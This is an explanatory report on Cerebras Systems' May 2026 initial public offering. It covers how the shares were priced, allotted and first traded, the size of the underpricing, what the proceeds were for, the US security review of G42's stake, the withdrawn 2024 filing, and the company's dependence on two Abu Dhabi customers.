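# The Cerebras initial public offering of May 2026

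## What Cerebras sold and how a US share offering works

Cerebras Systems, a maker of artificial intelligence (AI) chips in Sunnyvale, California, first sold shares to the public in May 2026. Cerebras (2026) announced on 13 May that it had priced 30 million shares at $185 each, for a total of $5.55 billion, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. According to Machine Herald (2026), the shares opened at $350 and closed that day at $311.07, 68% above the offering price. They later fell below the offering price, closing at $99.56 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). During trading on 1 December, they rose about 26% after Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). That put them near $125,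 still about a third below the offering price.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In some IPOs, founders and early investors sell some of their own shares, but all the shares sold in this one were new, so the company received the full price, less fees. Buyers received 13.9% of the shares that existed after the sale. Their shares carry one vote each, while most of the older shares carry 20.

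### The company

Five engineers founded Cerebras: Andrew Feldman (its chief executive), Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, Sean Lie and Jean-Philippe Fricker. They had worked together at SeaMicro, a server company that Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 and sold to the chip company AMD in 2012 for $334 million. Accounts give Cerebras's founding year as 2015 or 2016. The founders date the idea to 2015 and incorporated the company in April 2016.

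Chipmakers normally print many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, then cut it up. Cerebras trims the wafer to a square, keeps it in one piece and sells it as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. The current version, the WSE-3, has 58 times the area of Nvidia's B200 chip. The founders reasoned that data moves far faster within a chip than between chips, so one very large chip should lose less time than many small ones. Nobody had managed to sell such a processor before, and the difficulties were mostly in powering it, cooling it and mounting it without cracking the silicon. At one stage the company was spending about $8 million a month, and it did not have a working product until July 2019.

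In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders admit that Cerebras's early machines "struggled to find a home" outside a few laboratories and drug companies. Revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million. Then the success of ChatGPT drew money into AI computing, and in July 2023 G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay around $100 million for the first of a planned series of supercomputers. In August 2024 Cerebras opened an online service for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Revenue reached $510.0 million in 2025.

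About 70% of that came from hardware, which customers bought outright. The rest came from "cloud and other services", chiefly computing that customers rent by the month or pay for by the amount of text a model processes. Private investors financed the company until the IPO, paying $14.66 a share in 2024, $36.23 in September 2025 and $89.01 in early 2026. Months later, the public paid a little over twice that last price.

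### From the filing to the first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The main part of the registration is the prospectus, a legal document describing the company, its risks and the terms of the offering. SEC staff check the disclosure in drafts and ask for corrections, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of the Cerebras prospectus carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. A company may submit drafts confidentially before it publishes one. Cerebras did so early in 2026, months after it withdrew a registration from 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026).

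Cerebras also used the lighter rules that Congress created in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", which must have annual revenue below $1.235 billion. It could present two years of audited accounts instead of the three required of larger companies, and it did not need its auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls. The second exemption matters because Cerebras disclosed in the prospectus that it had found material weaknesses in those controls.

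The company then sets a price range, an estimate of what investors will pay per share. On 4 May, Cerebras proposed selling 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. On 11 May, it raised the offering to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, as reported in Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026).

Once the price range is set, the company's managers go on a roadshow, a round of meetings with large investors, while the underwriters take orders. Underwriters are banks that advise on the price, buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays led the group for Cerebras. Each investor tells the banks how many shares it would buy and up to what price, and the banks add up the replies in an order book. The ratio of shares ordered to shares on offer is called the oversubscription, which Machine Herald reported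 as 20 for Cerebras. This ratio overstates demand because orders aren't binding until the price is final, and an investor who expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for ten times what it wants.

The offer price, which investors paid in the offering itself, was set on 13 May. Cerebras said it negotiated the price with the three lead banks, considering its prospects, its sales and earnings, and the price-to-sales and price-to-earnings ratios of similar companies. The banks bought each share for $180.65 and resold it for $185, a margin of 2.35%, or $130.4 million in total. They had to buy all 30 million shares if they bought any, so in principle they took on the risk of unsold stock, though the risk was slight because the order book was full.

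The banks then decide how many shares each investor gets, a step called allocation. Cerebras had asked them to set aside up to 1.5 million shares, 5% of the base offering, for long-serving employees and people its managers named. That group could include business partners, friends and family.

On the morning of 14 May, the first trading day, Nasdaq collected orders to buy and sell and opened trading at a price that matched them. From then on, investors traded with one another. Cerebras received nothing from the difference between the $185 offer price and the $350 opening price. An investor who had been allocated shares in the offering could sell them at once and keep that difference.

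### What happens after the first trade

Underwriters usually sell more shares than the base offering contains. Cerebras's underwriters could sell up to 4.5 million extra and be sure of obtaining them because they held an over-allotment option, the right to buy that many more shares from the company within 30 days at the offer price less their margin. If the market price had fallen below the $185 offer price, they could have bought the extra shares on the exchange instead, which would have supported the price. The price rose, so they used the option in full. At the first day's close, 4.5 million shares would have cost them about $1.4 billion on the exchange, compared with $813 million under the option. When the sale closed on 15 May, Cerebras (2026) reported totals of 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion before fees. The IPO is therefore reported as raising either $5.55 billion, which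 excludes the option, or $6.38 billion, which includes it.

Lock-up agreements, which bar insiders and earlier investors from selling for a set time after an offering, covered substantially all of Cerebras's existing stock. Of almost 220 million shares, only the 34.5 million new ones and a small early release for employees could be traded on the first day. The price of $311.07 therefore reflected trading in less than a fifth of the company. Lock-ups often end on a single date, typically after 180 days, but the one at Cerebras loosened in stages from the first trading day and was to end by 9 November 2026 at the latest.

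A listed company must also report its results every quarter. The audited accounts in the prospectus stopped at 31 December 2025, four and a half months before the sale, and investors could use the first quarterly reports to compare the company's description of itself with its later results. Cerebras tied some of the lock-up releases to these reports, allowing insiders to sell a further part of their holdings from the second trading day after each one. Investors therefore got news about the business within days of more shares becoming available for sale, which makes it harder to tell which of the two moved the price.

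### What the money was for

After the banks' margin and about $11 million in other costs, Cerebras expected to keep $5,408.5 million, or $6,221.4 million with the over-allotment option. It planned to use the money for working capital, operating expenses and capital expenditure, and possibly for acquisitions, though it had not agreed to any. Management kept "broad discretion" over how to spend it.

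Cerebras planned to use a specific amount of the proceeds to pay income tax on employees' shares. It had paid its staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that took effect only once an employee had served a set time and the company had gone public. The IPO met the second condition for about 4.8 million shares, and income tax on them fell due. Cerebras planned to hold back 2,249,088 of those shares and pay the tax in cash, which came to $416.1 million at $185 a share. Nearly 8% of the net proceeds from the base offering would go to tax authorities on behalf of employees.

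Cerebras needed the remaining $5 billion because it was shifting towards renting out computing. When it sells a machine, it recovers the cost at delivery or earlier, since large customers have paid deposits. When it rents out computing, it has to build the machines for itself, lease a building with enough power and cooling, and then collect the rent over several years. As it made this shift, its purchases of property and equipment rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025, when its operations used $10.1 million of cash. It has far more to build under its December 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which requires it to supply computing capacity that draws 750 megawatts of electricity. OpenAI lent it about $1.0 billion in January 2026 towards the building work, and Cerebras warned investors that it expected to need significant additional capital for its cloud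 business.

Cerebras's cash reserves were small compared with those plans. It held $701.7 million in cash and cash equivalents at the end of 2025, before the OpenAI loan and the private financing of early 2026. Cerebras calculated that the base offering alone would have raised that balance to $5.69 billion.

Buyers paid $185 a share. After the sale, the company's tangible assets minus its debts came to $29.51 a share, so the other $155.49 paid for business that Cerebras had yet to do. A gap of this kind is common when a growing company lists. Cerebras also compared the $185 with an average of $5.07 paid by existing shareholders, which is misleading because $5.07 is the book value of the older shares before the offering. At that price, existing shareholders would have put in $939 million in total, but the balance sheet lists the private investors' preferred stock alone at $1.93 billion.

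### What a judge of the offering has to settle

Book value is not enough to judge whether $185 a share was a fair price, let alone $350. An investor first needs to know how the banks arrived at $185 when the market opened so far above it, and who received shares at that price. The customers also matter, because G42 and a university in the same city supplied most of the revenue, and their role in the business is relevant to why the first attempt at a listing failed. The accounts are needed to establish whether the profit reported for 2025 came from selling computers, and the contracts with OpenAI and Amazon are needed to establish how much future revenue is firm and what Cerebras gave in return for it.

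All of these sales depend on the claim that a wafer-sized chip produces answers faster. That claim has to be checked, including against the newest machines from Nvidia and others, before one can judge what the whole company was worth in May 2026 and whether those who warned of a bubble had a case. A shareholder also needs to know who controls the votes and when insiders may sell. The report then uses the results since the listing to explain why the shares fell to little more than half the offer price, and considers how much investors can learn from one company's experience about the other AI companies that want to list.

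## How the shares were priced, allotted and first traded

### From $115 to $185

Cerebras and its banks raised the price twice in nine days, first in a revised draft of the prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), and then in their final negotiation. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026) lists the terms at each step:

| Date | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds before fees |
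|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115–125 | $3.22–3.50 billion |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150–160 | $4.50–4.80 billion |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion |

The sale raised nearly 60% more than the target at launch, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026). Most of the increase came from the higher price, since the two million extra shares account for only $370 million of it. At $185, Cerebras could have raised the original $3.5 billion by selling fewer than 19 million shares, leaving the existing owners with more of the company. It took the larger sum, which fits the amount of computing capacity it had promised to build.

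The first price range was a guess, because the banks had not yet begun to collect orders. The nearest guide was the $89.01 a share that private investors had paid early in the year. Banks have some reason to guess low, because investors take a later cut as a sign of weak demand, while an increase tends to attract attention. Even so, Jay Ritter (2026) found in *Initial Public Offerings*, his set of tables at the University of Florida, that 28% of US IPOs since 1980 priced below their original range and 23% above it. From 2020 to 2025, 16% priced below and 29% above.

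By 11 May the banks had a week of orders, which supported raising the midpoint of the price range by 29%, from $120 to $155. But investors had only two days to reconsider, using the same audited accounts as before. A rising price also attracts buyers who mainly want a quick gain and are likely to sell on the first day.

The final price increase, from $160 to $185 a share, brought Cerebras about $730 million more after fees. The banks had so many orders that they ran little risk of failing to sell the shares. The bigger risk was that the shares would fall on the first day of trading and make the funds that bought them wary of investing again. Cerebras had warned that it would need more capital, so it might have to return to those funds.

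Some funds may also refuse to pay a higher price. In the 2025 IPO of Figma, a design software company, executives wanted certain large institutions as long-term shareholders, but some of them "refused to pay much above the targeted price range", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olshan Law's *The Wall Street Journal Takes a Look at First Day Stock Pops*. Any such limit for Cerebras was loose, because the $185 offer price was 48% above the top of the first range.

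### Twenty orders for every share

Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported orders for more than 20 times the shares on offer. Taken literally, that means more than 600 million shares, costing over $111 billion. This is almost three times the 215.1 million shares that Cerebras would have outstanding after the offering. Investors did not expect to receive or pay for anywhere near that many.

Investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more shares than they want. As total orders grow, each investor can expect a smaller fraction of its request, so the next fund has to ask for even more. The main restraint is the risk of receiving the full order, which falls as word spreads that the offering is oversubscribed.

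A ratio of 20 could therefore reflect very different levels of real demand. Real demand was four times the supply if every investor asked for five times what it wanted, but only equal to the supply if every investor asked for 20 times what it wanted.

The ratio also doesn't show the most each investor would pay. One investor may order at any price and another only up to $160, so outsiders who know only the total cannot tell how many orders would have remained at $200 or $250. The banks can, because they see each investor's limit. The ratio doesn't show how long buyers meant to keep their shares either.

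Banks keep their order books private, so the public relies on press reports and people close to the deal. One such person, David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital, said the offering was "20x oversubscribed", as quoted in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. His firm had invested in Cerebras only months earlier and stood to gain from a strong debut.

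Bets placed before the listing also suggested that $185 was low. Traders who bet on the opening price through contracts on the Hyperliquid exchange expected a large jump, though a smaller one than occurred, according to Stocktwits' *Cerebras IPO Blew Past Every Estimate* (2026). Their prices are better evidence of demand than the size of the order book, because these traders were risking their own money and had no reason to inflate their orders to allow for rationing.

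### Who received the shares

Morgan Stanley bought 9.84 million of the 30 million shares for resale, Citigroup and Barclays 5.91 million each, and UBS 3.26 million. Eight smaller firms bought the rest. Cerebras published these figures in the prospectus, but no list of the investors who bought from the banks. US companies do not normally publish one.

Morgan Stanley also administered the programme for the 1.5 million shares set aside for employees and the managers' nominees. Any shares these buyers declined went to the public. The buyers could sell immediately unless they were under a lock-up for another reason, such as being employees who already held shares.

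If they took all 1.5 million shares, they paid $277.5 million for stock worth $466.6 million at the first day's close. Their $189 million gain exceeded the underwriters' total fees. A place in the offering was a reasonable reward for an engineer who had spent years on a chip that few people wanted. It is harder to justify for a business contact of the management, because the managers who negotiated the price also chose some of the people who would profit if it was low.

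### The first day in numbers

The opening price of $350 was 89% above the offer price, as noted in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026). Nasdaq temporarily halted trading because the price was moving fast. At the closing price of $311.07, investors who had been allotted shares had gained $126.07 a share, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 11%.

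Economists call this gap underpricing, and they measure its cost to the company as "money left on the table". Ritter (2025), in *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm*, defines this as the first closing price minus the offer price, multiplied by the number of shares sold, without the over-allotment shares:

($311.07 − $185.00) × 30,000,000 = $3.78 billion

Including the over-allotment shares, which bring the total to 34.5 million, the sum is $4.35 billion. This is the better measure of what buyers gained, because the banks sold all of those shares at $185. The smaller figure, which leaves out the over-allotment shares, is useful for comparison with other companies.

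| Company | Year | Offer price | First close | Rise | Left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 2026 | $135 | $160.75 | 19% | $14.5 billion |
| Visa | 2008 | $44 | $56.50 | 28% | $5.08 billion |
| Airbnb | 2020 | $68 | $144.71 | 113% | $3.94 billion |
| Cerebras | 2026 | $185 | $311.07 | 68% | $3.78 billion |
| Snowflake | 2020 | $120 | $253.93 | 112% | $3.75 billion |
| Rivian | 2021 | $78 | $100.73 | 29% | $3.48 billion |

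Tully (2026) reported in *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX's blockbuster IPO* that Cerebras ranked third by money left on the table when it listed, and that SpaceX pushed it to fourth a month later. The ranking is not adjusted for inflation and excludes foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, such as Alibaba, which left $8.3 billion on the table in 2014. Even so, Cerebras alone left slightly more than the $3.72 billion left by all 72 US IPOs of 2024 in Ritter's tables combined.

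The percentage gain was also high. US IPOs from 1980 to 2025 rose by an average of 19.0% on the first day, and half of them rose by 7.0% or less. Technology companies averaged 31.2%. The average IPO did as well as Cerebras only in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, when it rose by 71.2%.

Existing shareholders bore the cost. Ritter (2019), in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table*, calculates such costs by holding the sum raised and the company's value after the offering fixed, then varying the offer price. At the first close, all 215.1 million Cerebras shares were worth $66.9 billion. At that valuation, $5.55 billion would have bought 8.3% of the company, but buyers in the offering received 13.9%, a difference worth $3.78 billion.

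The direct cost of the offering, the banks' margin, was far smaller at 2.35%, or $4.3475 a share. The banks could pass up to $2.6085 of that to other dealers who helped sell the stock. The customary fee is 7% for smaller offerings of $39 million to $157 million, the range covered by the chart *Gross Spread for Moderate Size IPOs, 1980-2025*. At that rate, Cerebras would have paid $388.5 million instead of $130.4 million.

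Some of the banks also obtained the right to take part in any further share sale by Cerebras until September 2026. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, counts that right as compensation worth 1% of the proceeds, or $55.5 million. Even with this added, the banks' compensation was much smaller than the cost of the underpricing, which was 29 times the cash fee.

The banks used the full over-allotment option within two days, bringing the total raised to the $6.38 billion Cerebras reported in its closing statement. They earned another $19.6 million in fees on the extra 4.5 million shares. At the close of the first day of trading, those shares were worth $567 million more than buyers had paid for them.

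By using the option so early, the banks gave up the chance to support the price later by buying those shares on the exchange. They were also allowed to sell more shares than the option covered, which banks do when they expect a weak debut. They would then have had to buy the excess on the exchange, losing about $126 a share at the first day's closing price.

### Why the offer price was so far below the market

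One explanation is that a low price rewards investors for revealing what they would pay. Large funds have reason to understate this amount because the banks use their answers to set the price. To get honest answers, the banks give the more forthcoming funds larger allocations and raise the price less than the answers would justify. If this is right, first-day gains should be largest in offerings whose price has already been raised, and Ritter's data show that they are. Since 1980, IPOs priced above their original range have risen by an average of 50% on the first day, compared with 12% for those priced within it and 3% for those priced below it.

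Cerebras fits this pattern. The offer price was $65 above the midpoint of the first range, about a third of the $191 by which the first close exceeded that midpoint. The size of the reward is harder to explain, because it is difficult to see what the funds could have told the banks in private that was worth $3.78 billion. Quartz attributed the demand partly to a general rush into AI chip stocks, which the banks could observe without paying anyone.

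The economist Kevin Rock offered a different explanation in 1986, known as the winner's curse. Suppose one new share is about to rise by 20% and another to fall by 10%. Well-informed investors order only the first. An outsider who orders $100 of each receives perhaps $10 of the first, because so many investors ordered it, and the full $100 of the second. The outsider gains $2 on the first and loses $10 on the second. Outsiders would stop taking part unless companies priced their shares low enough, on average, to make up for this.

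The danger that Rock described is real, as 24% of US IPOs in 2025 closed below the offer price on their first day. But it should matter least for large, well-known companies, because outsiders can learn a good deal about them. *Analysis of 45 Years of U.S. Large-Cap IPOs* (Yu, 2026) uses Ritter's figures to put the average first-day gain for large US companies at only about 10%. Since 2001 the average has been 22% for companies with annual sales of $100 million to $500 million and 13% for those with more. Cerebras, with sales of $510 million, was just above that line, and its offering was the most anticipated of the year up to that point. The need to keep outsiders interested might explain a gain of 10% or 20%, but it is unlikely to explain Cerebras's gain of 68%.

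The banks' incentives are consistent with the evidence, although outsiders can't check whether the banks acted on them. Each dollar cut from the price loses the banks 2.35 cents a share in fees and gains their clients a dollar a share. A bank therefore does better from a low price if clients return more than 2.35 cents of each dollar they gain, for instance by paying it generous commissions on their trades. Tully raised this possibility about SpaceX, calling such payments "soft dollars". Pricing Cerebras at $311.07 would have earned the banks another $89 million in fees and eliminated their clients' $3.78 billion gain.

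The banks also had reasons to keep Cerebras content, since nine of them or their affiliates were lending to the company and several hoped to sell its shares again. Determining whether favours played a part would require the list of allocations and the commissions that each investor paid in the following months.

A company that distrusts its banks can use an auction, as Google did in 2004, or list its existing shares directly on an exchange, as Spotify did in 2018 and Palantir in 2020. Tully argued that SpaceX should have considered these methods. Neither would clearly have served Cerebras better. Google's shares rose 18% on their first day despite the auction. Spotify and Palantir raised no money for themselves in their listings, whereas Cerebras needed billions.

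Ritter and his co-author Tim Loughran argued that existing owners usually do not object to the loss from underpricing, because they learn of it at the same moment as a much larger gain. The owners of Cerebras held about 185 million shares after the offering, worth $22 billion at the midpoint of the first range and $58 billion at the first close, so the $3.78 billion loss probably troubled few of them.

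All of these explanations assume that the shares could have been sold for much more. That may be wrong, because the float, meaning the number of shares free to trade, was small. The base offering was about 14% of the company, and lock-ups kept most of the older shareholders from selling even if they thought $311 was too much. Funds that had received a small part of their order had to bid for this limited supply, so the most eager buyers set the price.

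The survey *Why would an issuer underprice its shares in an IPO?* cites several writers who regard this as the main cause of first-day jumps. Two of them, Henry and O'Brien, studied trading volume and, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary, concluded that thin trading can make companies' losses look larger than they are. On this view, Cerebras could not have sold 30 million shares at $311.07, because that was the price of only the last few shares traded.

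Later prices give this some support. Recent IPOs rose by an average of 32% after the first day of trading but were down 26% after 12 months, according to J.P. Morgan figures in The New York Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX briefly falls below IPO price of US$135*. Prices should follow this pattern if scarcity pushes them up at first and more shares then come on sale. Cerebras had fallen below $185 by July, though one company's shares can fall for many other reasons.

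Trading volumes in earlier offerings, however, suggest that far more than a handful of Cerebras shares were traded. In a second set of tables, also called *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) looked at US companies whose shares rose by more than 60%. Since 2001, trading on the busiest of their first three days has averaged 118.6% of the number of shares sold in the offering. At that rate, about 36 million Cerebras shares would have changed hands in a day. Some of that trading is short-term traders passing the same shares among themselves, so it does not amount to lasting demand for 36 million shares.

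The highest price at which Cerebras could have sold the whole offering was probably between $185 and $311. If it was about $248, the midpoint, the company gave up $1.9 billion on the base offering, more than 14 times what it paid the banks.

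## The Emirati customers and the withdrawn first attempt

Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024. At the time, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, supplied nearly all of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 5% of the company. US security officials spent months examining the planned purchase, and Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025. By the time it filed again, on 17 April 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi had replaced G42 as its largest customer.

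### The filing of 2024

Cerebras's revenue had jumped from $8.7 million in the first half of 2023 to $136.4 million in the first half of 2024. The company disclosed in the filing's *Risk Factors* section that G42 had accounted for 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. All its other customers together had spent about $13 million in 2023 and $18 million in those six months. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* described the technology's advantages as obvious but remarked on how little government agencies and the big cloud companies had bought.

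In May 2024, G42 committed to $1.43 billion in purchases from Cerebras by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses*. But from January 2024 to March 2025, Cerebras booked only about $310 million in sales to G42. By March 2026, a year after the deadline, its combined sales to G42 and the university since the start of 2024 had reached only about $830 million.

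The gap doesn't prove that G42 broke its promise, because Cerebras usually books a hardware sale when it delivers the machine, and part of the $1.43 billion may have been for services that run for years. But an investor who treated the commitment as a forecast of sales by March 2025 would have overestimated them more than fourfold.

G42 was also an investor. An affiliate had bought 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). In 2024 G42 agreed to buy almost 23 million more shares at $14.66 each, for a total of $335 million, and could acquire more depending on how much equipment it ordered. The Next Platform reported rumors that Cerebras hoped to raise $750 million to $1 billion in the IPO at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion.

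### The review of G42's stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign investments in US companies for risks to national security. It can approve an investment, attach conditions or recommend that the president block it. Ordinary sales to foreign customers fall under a separate system of export licences.

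Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer* connected the review to officials' fears that American technology could reach China through G42. The group had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. It had to end its ties with Huawei and sign a security agreement with the US government to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft cleared, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025).

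Cerebras and G42 had notified CFIUS of the share purchase themselves. They later amended the notice to say that G42 would receive non-voting shares, which they argued were outside the committee's authority. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice. However, AGBI dates the start of the committee's review to a week after the IPO filing, and Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported on 25 March that the stake was still holding up the listing. Six days later, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

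EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that Cerebras had told investors in its prospectus that the purchase no longer needed clearance because the shares would carry no votes. Several outlets described the settlement as a clearance, but on this account the committee never certified G42 as a safe partner. The settlement concerned the kind of shares G42 could own and did not affect its purchases of computers, on which Cerebras depended far more.

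### The withdrawal and the private rounds

Cerebras did not go public in the months after the review ended. In September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and in October it withdrew the filing.

Semafor wrote that the withdrawal came "amid scrutiny from US regulators". Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that investors in 2024 had worried about G42, Cerebras's reliance on one customer and Feldman's old guilty plea in an accounting case. These concerns help explain the delay, but they are a less convincing reason for the withdrawal in October, six months after Cerebras announced its settlement with CFIUS.

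The private round probably mattered more. It raised slightly more than the reported target for the IPO, at a slightly higher valuation, so Cerebras no longer needed money from an IPO right away. The accounts in the filing also stopped at June 2024, and Cerebras would have had to update them before selling any shares.

Waiting turned out well for the existing owners. OpenAI signed its computing agreement in December 2025, and private investors put in another $1.0 billion early in 2026. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* puts the valuation in that round at $23 billion, almost three times the September 2025 figure. The offer price then valued the outstanding shares at $39.8 billion, about five times the valuation Cerebras had reportedly hoped for in 2024.

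G42 missed most of this gain because it apparently never completed its $335 million purchase. Cerebras had no non-voting shares outstanding at the end of 2025, and Semafor reported that December that G42 no longer appeared on the list of investors. At the offer price, the shares it had agreed to buy would have been worth $4.2 billion. (The share-purchase contract also produced an accounting gain for Cerebras, which inflated its reported profit for 2025.)

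### One dependence or two

In the new filing, Cerebras could show that it depended less on G42, whose share of revenue had fallen from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. But the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 62% of revenue in 2025. The university bought about $316 million of computers and services that year, and G42 bought about $122 million. Together they spent $439 million, while all other customers spent $71 million.

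| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Both | All other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $290 million | 85% | under 10% | at least 85% | at most $44 million |
| 2025 | $510 million | 24% | 62% | 86% | $71 million |
| January–March 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% | 88% | $12 million |
| January–March 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% | 74% | $50 million |

The quarterly percentages come from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a listed company, which refers to the two buyers only as Customer A and Customer B. Customer A owed 78% of unpaid bills at the end of 2025, which matches the 77.9% that Cerebras attributed to MBZUAI in the prospectus. Customer A must therefore be MBZUAI, and Customer B, which Cerebras describes as a related party of Customer A, must be G42.

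Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* takes the optimistic view, counting Cerebras's deals with MBZUAI, OpenAI and Amazon as offsetting its reliance on G42. It also mistakenly gives MBZUAI's share of 2025 revenue as 78%, which is the university's share of the unpaid bills owed to Cerebras.

Cerebras's customer concentration fell sharply in 2025 if G42 and MBZUAI count as two customers, but rose slightly if they count as one. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each customer's share of revenue and adding the results, which gives 1 for a company with a single customer and close to 0 for one with thousands. Cerebras scored 0.72 in 2024. Its 2025 score is 0.44 with G42 and MBZUAI counted separately and 0.74 with them combined. These scores leave out the small customers, whose squares add very little.

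Cerebras reports that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties under US accounting rules. Broadly, that means one controls or can significantly influence the other, or a third party has such power over both. The rule exists because related parties might not act independently. But they don't necessarily share a budget, and MBZUAI, as a university, can have its own reasons to buy computers. If G42 lost interest in wafer-sized chips because its engineers preferred another design, MBZUAI might well keep buying them.

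For most of the risks an investor would worry about, though, G42 and MBZUAI are better treated as one customer. A change in US policy towards the United Arab Emirates would affect both, and so might a decision in Abu Dhabi to spend less on computing or to buy it elsewhere. In 2025, sales to G42 fell by about $124 million, while sales to MBZUAI rose by at least $287 million. These figures are consistent with some of the buying having moved from G42 to MBZUAI, but they can't establish that it did.

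### Cerebras's case for progress

Results from early 2026 gave better evidence that the customer base was widening. The two Emirati customers supplied 74% of revenue in the first quarter, down from 88% a year before. Their spending grew from about $88 million to $143 million, but their share fell because other customers' spending grew faster, from about $12 million to $50 million. OpenAI accounted for $16.9 million of the $50 million, and sales to the remaining customers still almost tripled.

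Cerebras also had new customers and partners. In its August results, Cerebras (2026) announced that its cloud business had nearly quadrupled in a year and named AMD and the security company CrowdStrike as customers or partners alongside OpenAI and Amazon. According to Webull, it signed six deals of more than $30 million in the second quarter, and its customers included Figma, the payments company Block and the drugmaker GSK. In October it announced a partnership with Oracle. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that a deal with Microsoft helped lift the shares by 17% in November.

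Some of this progress had not yet produced revenue. Oracle plans to offer Cerebras's service in 2027, and the companies haven't disclosed how much equipment is involved. Cerebras told investors to expect its first revenue from the largest cloud companies in mid-2027. It warned in the prospectus that many of its inference customers are startups that need a lot of capital and may not survive.

Growth in the cloud business doesn't necessarily mean more customers. "Cloud and other services" brought in $82.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than all the non-Emirati customers spent with Cerebras in total, so at least $32 million of it must have come from G42 and MBZUAI.

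Analysts who read the April filing were less impressed than the investors who bought shares in May. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called the quality of the growth "fragile", since none of the smaller customers spent enough to reduce the reliance on the top two. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) said Cerebras had still not addressed the risks of customer concentration and geopolitics. This is a little harsh, because the agreement with OpenAI was already in force and would make the Emirati share fall steeply as Cerebras delivered the capacity, though mainly by making Cerebras dependent on OpenAI.

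Relying on one customer helped Cerebras at first, because G42's orders let it build and run its machines in large numbers. Investors in 2026 had to judge what would happen if that customer, or its successor, stopped buying.

### How a few large customers can hurt a supplier

The most ordinary risk is uneven orders. G42 bought about $64 million from Cerebras in the first quarter of 2025, then averaged less than $20 million a quarter over the rest of the year. MBZUAI bought $24 million in the first quarter, then averaged $97 million a quarter. If MBZUAI had ordered six months later, Cerebras would have reported a collapse in sales in mid-2025 instead of 76% growth for the year.

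Trouble of this kind may appear on the balance sheet before it affects revenue. Cerebras records customers' deposits as a liability until it delivers. Falling deposits without new orders suggest weak quarters ahead. Cash can also fall, because customers have already paid for what Cerebras is delivering. In the first quarter of 2025, deposits fell by $160 million and Cerebras's operations used $55 million in cash, despite healthy revenue. At the end of March 2026, deposits stood at $368 million, up slightly from three months earlier.

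MBZUAI owed 77.9% of Cerebras's unpaid bills at the end of 2025, but the total was only $50.4 million. The university's part was about $39 million, or some 45 days of its purchases. Cerebras could have absorbed the loss if MBZUAI had refused to pay, but losing the university's future orders would have been far worse.

A dominant customer can also demand better terms, because the supplier has nowhere else to sell as much. Sacra links lower margins in early 2024 to volume discounts for G42. The gross margin on hardware, the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the machine, rose from 31% in the first quarter of 2025 to 41% a year later, so the Emirati customers don't seem to have been forcing prices down at that point. However, a customer can also take its discount in shares, which affects the reported margin much later.

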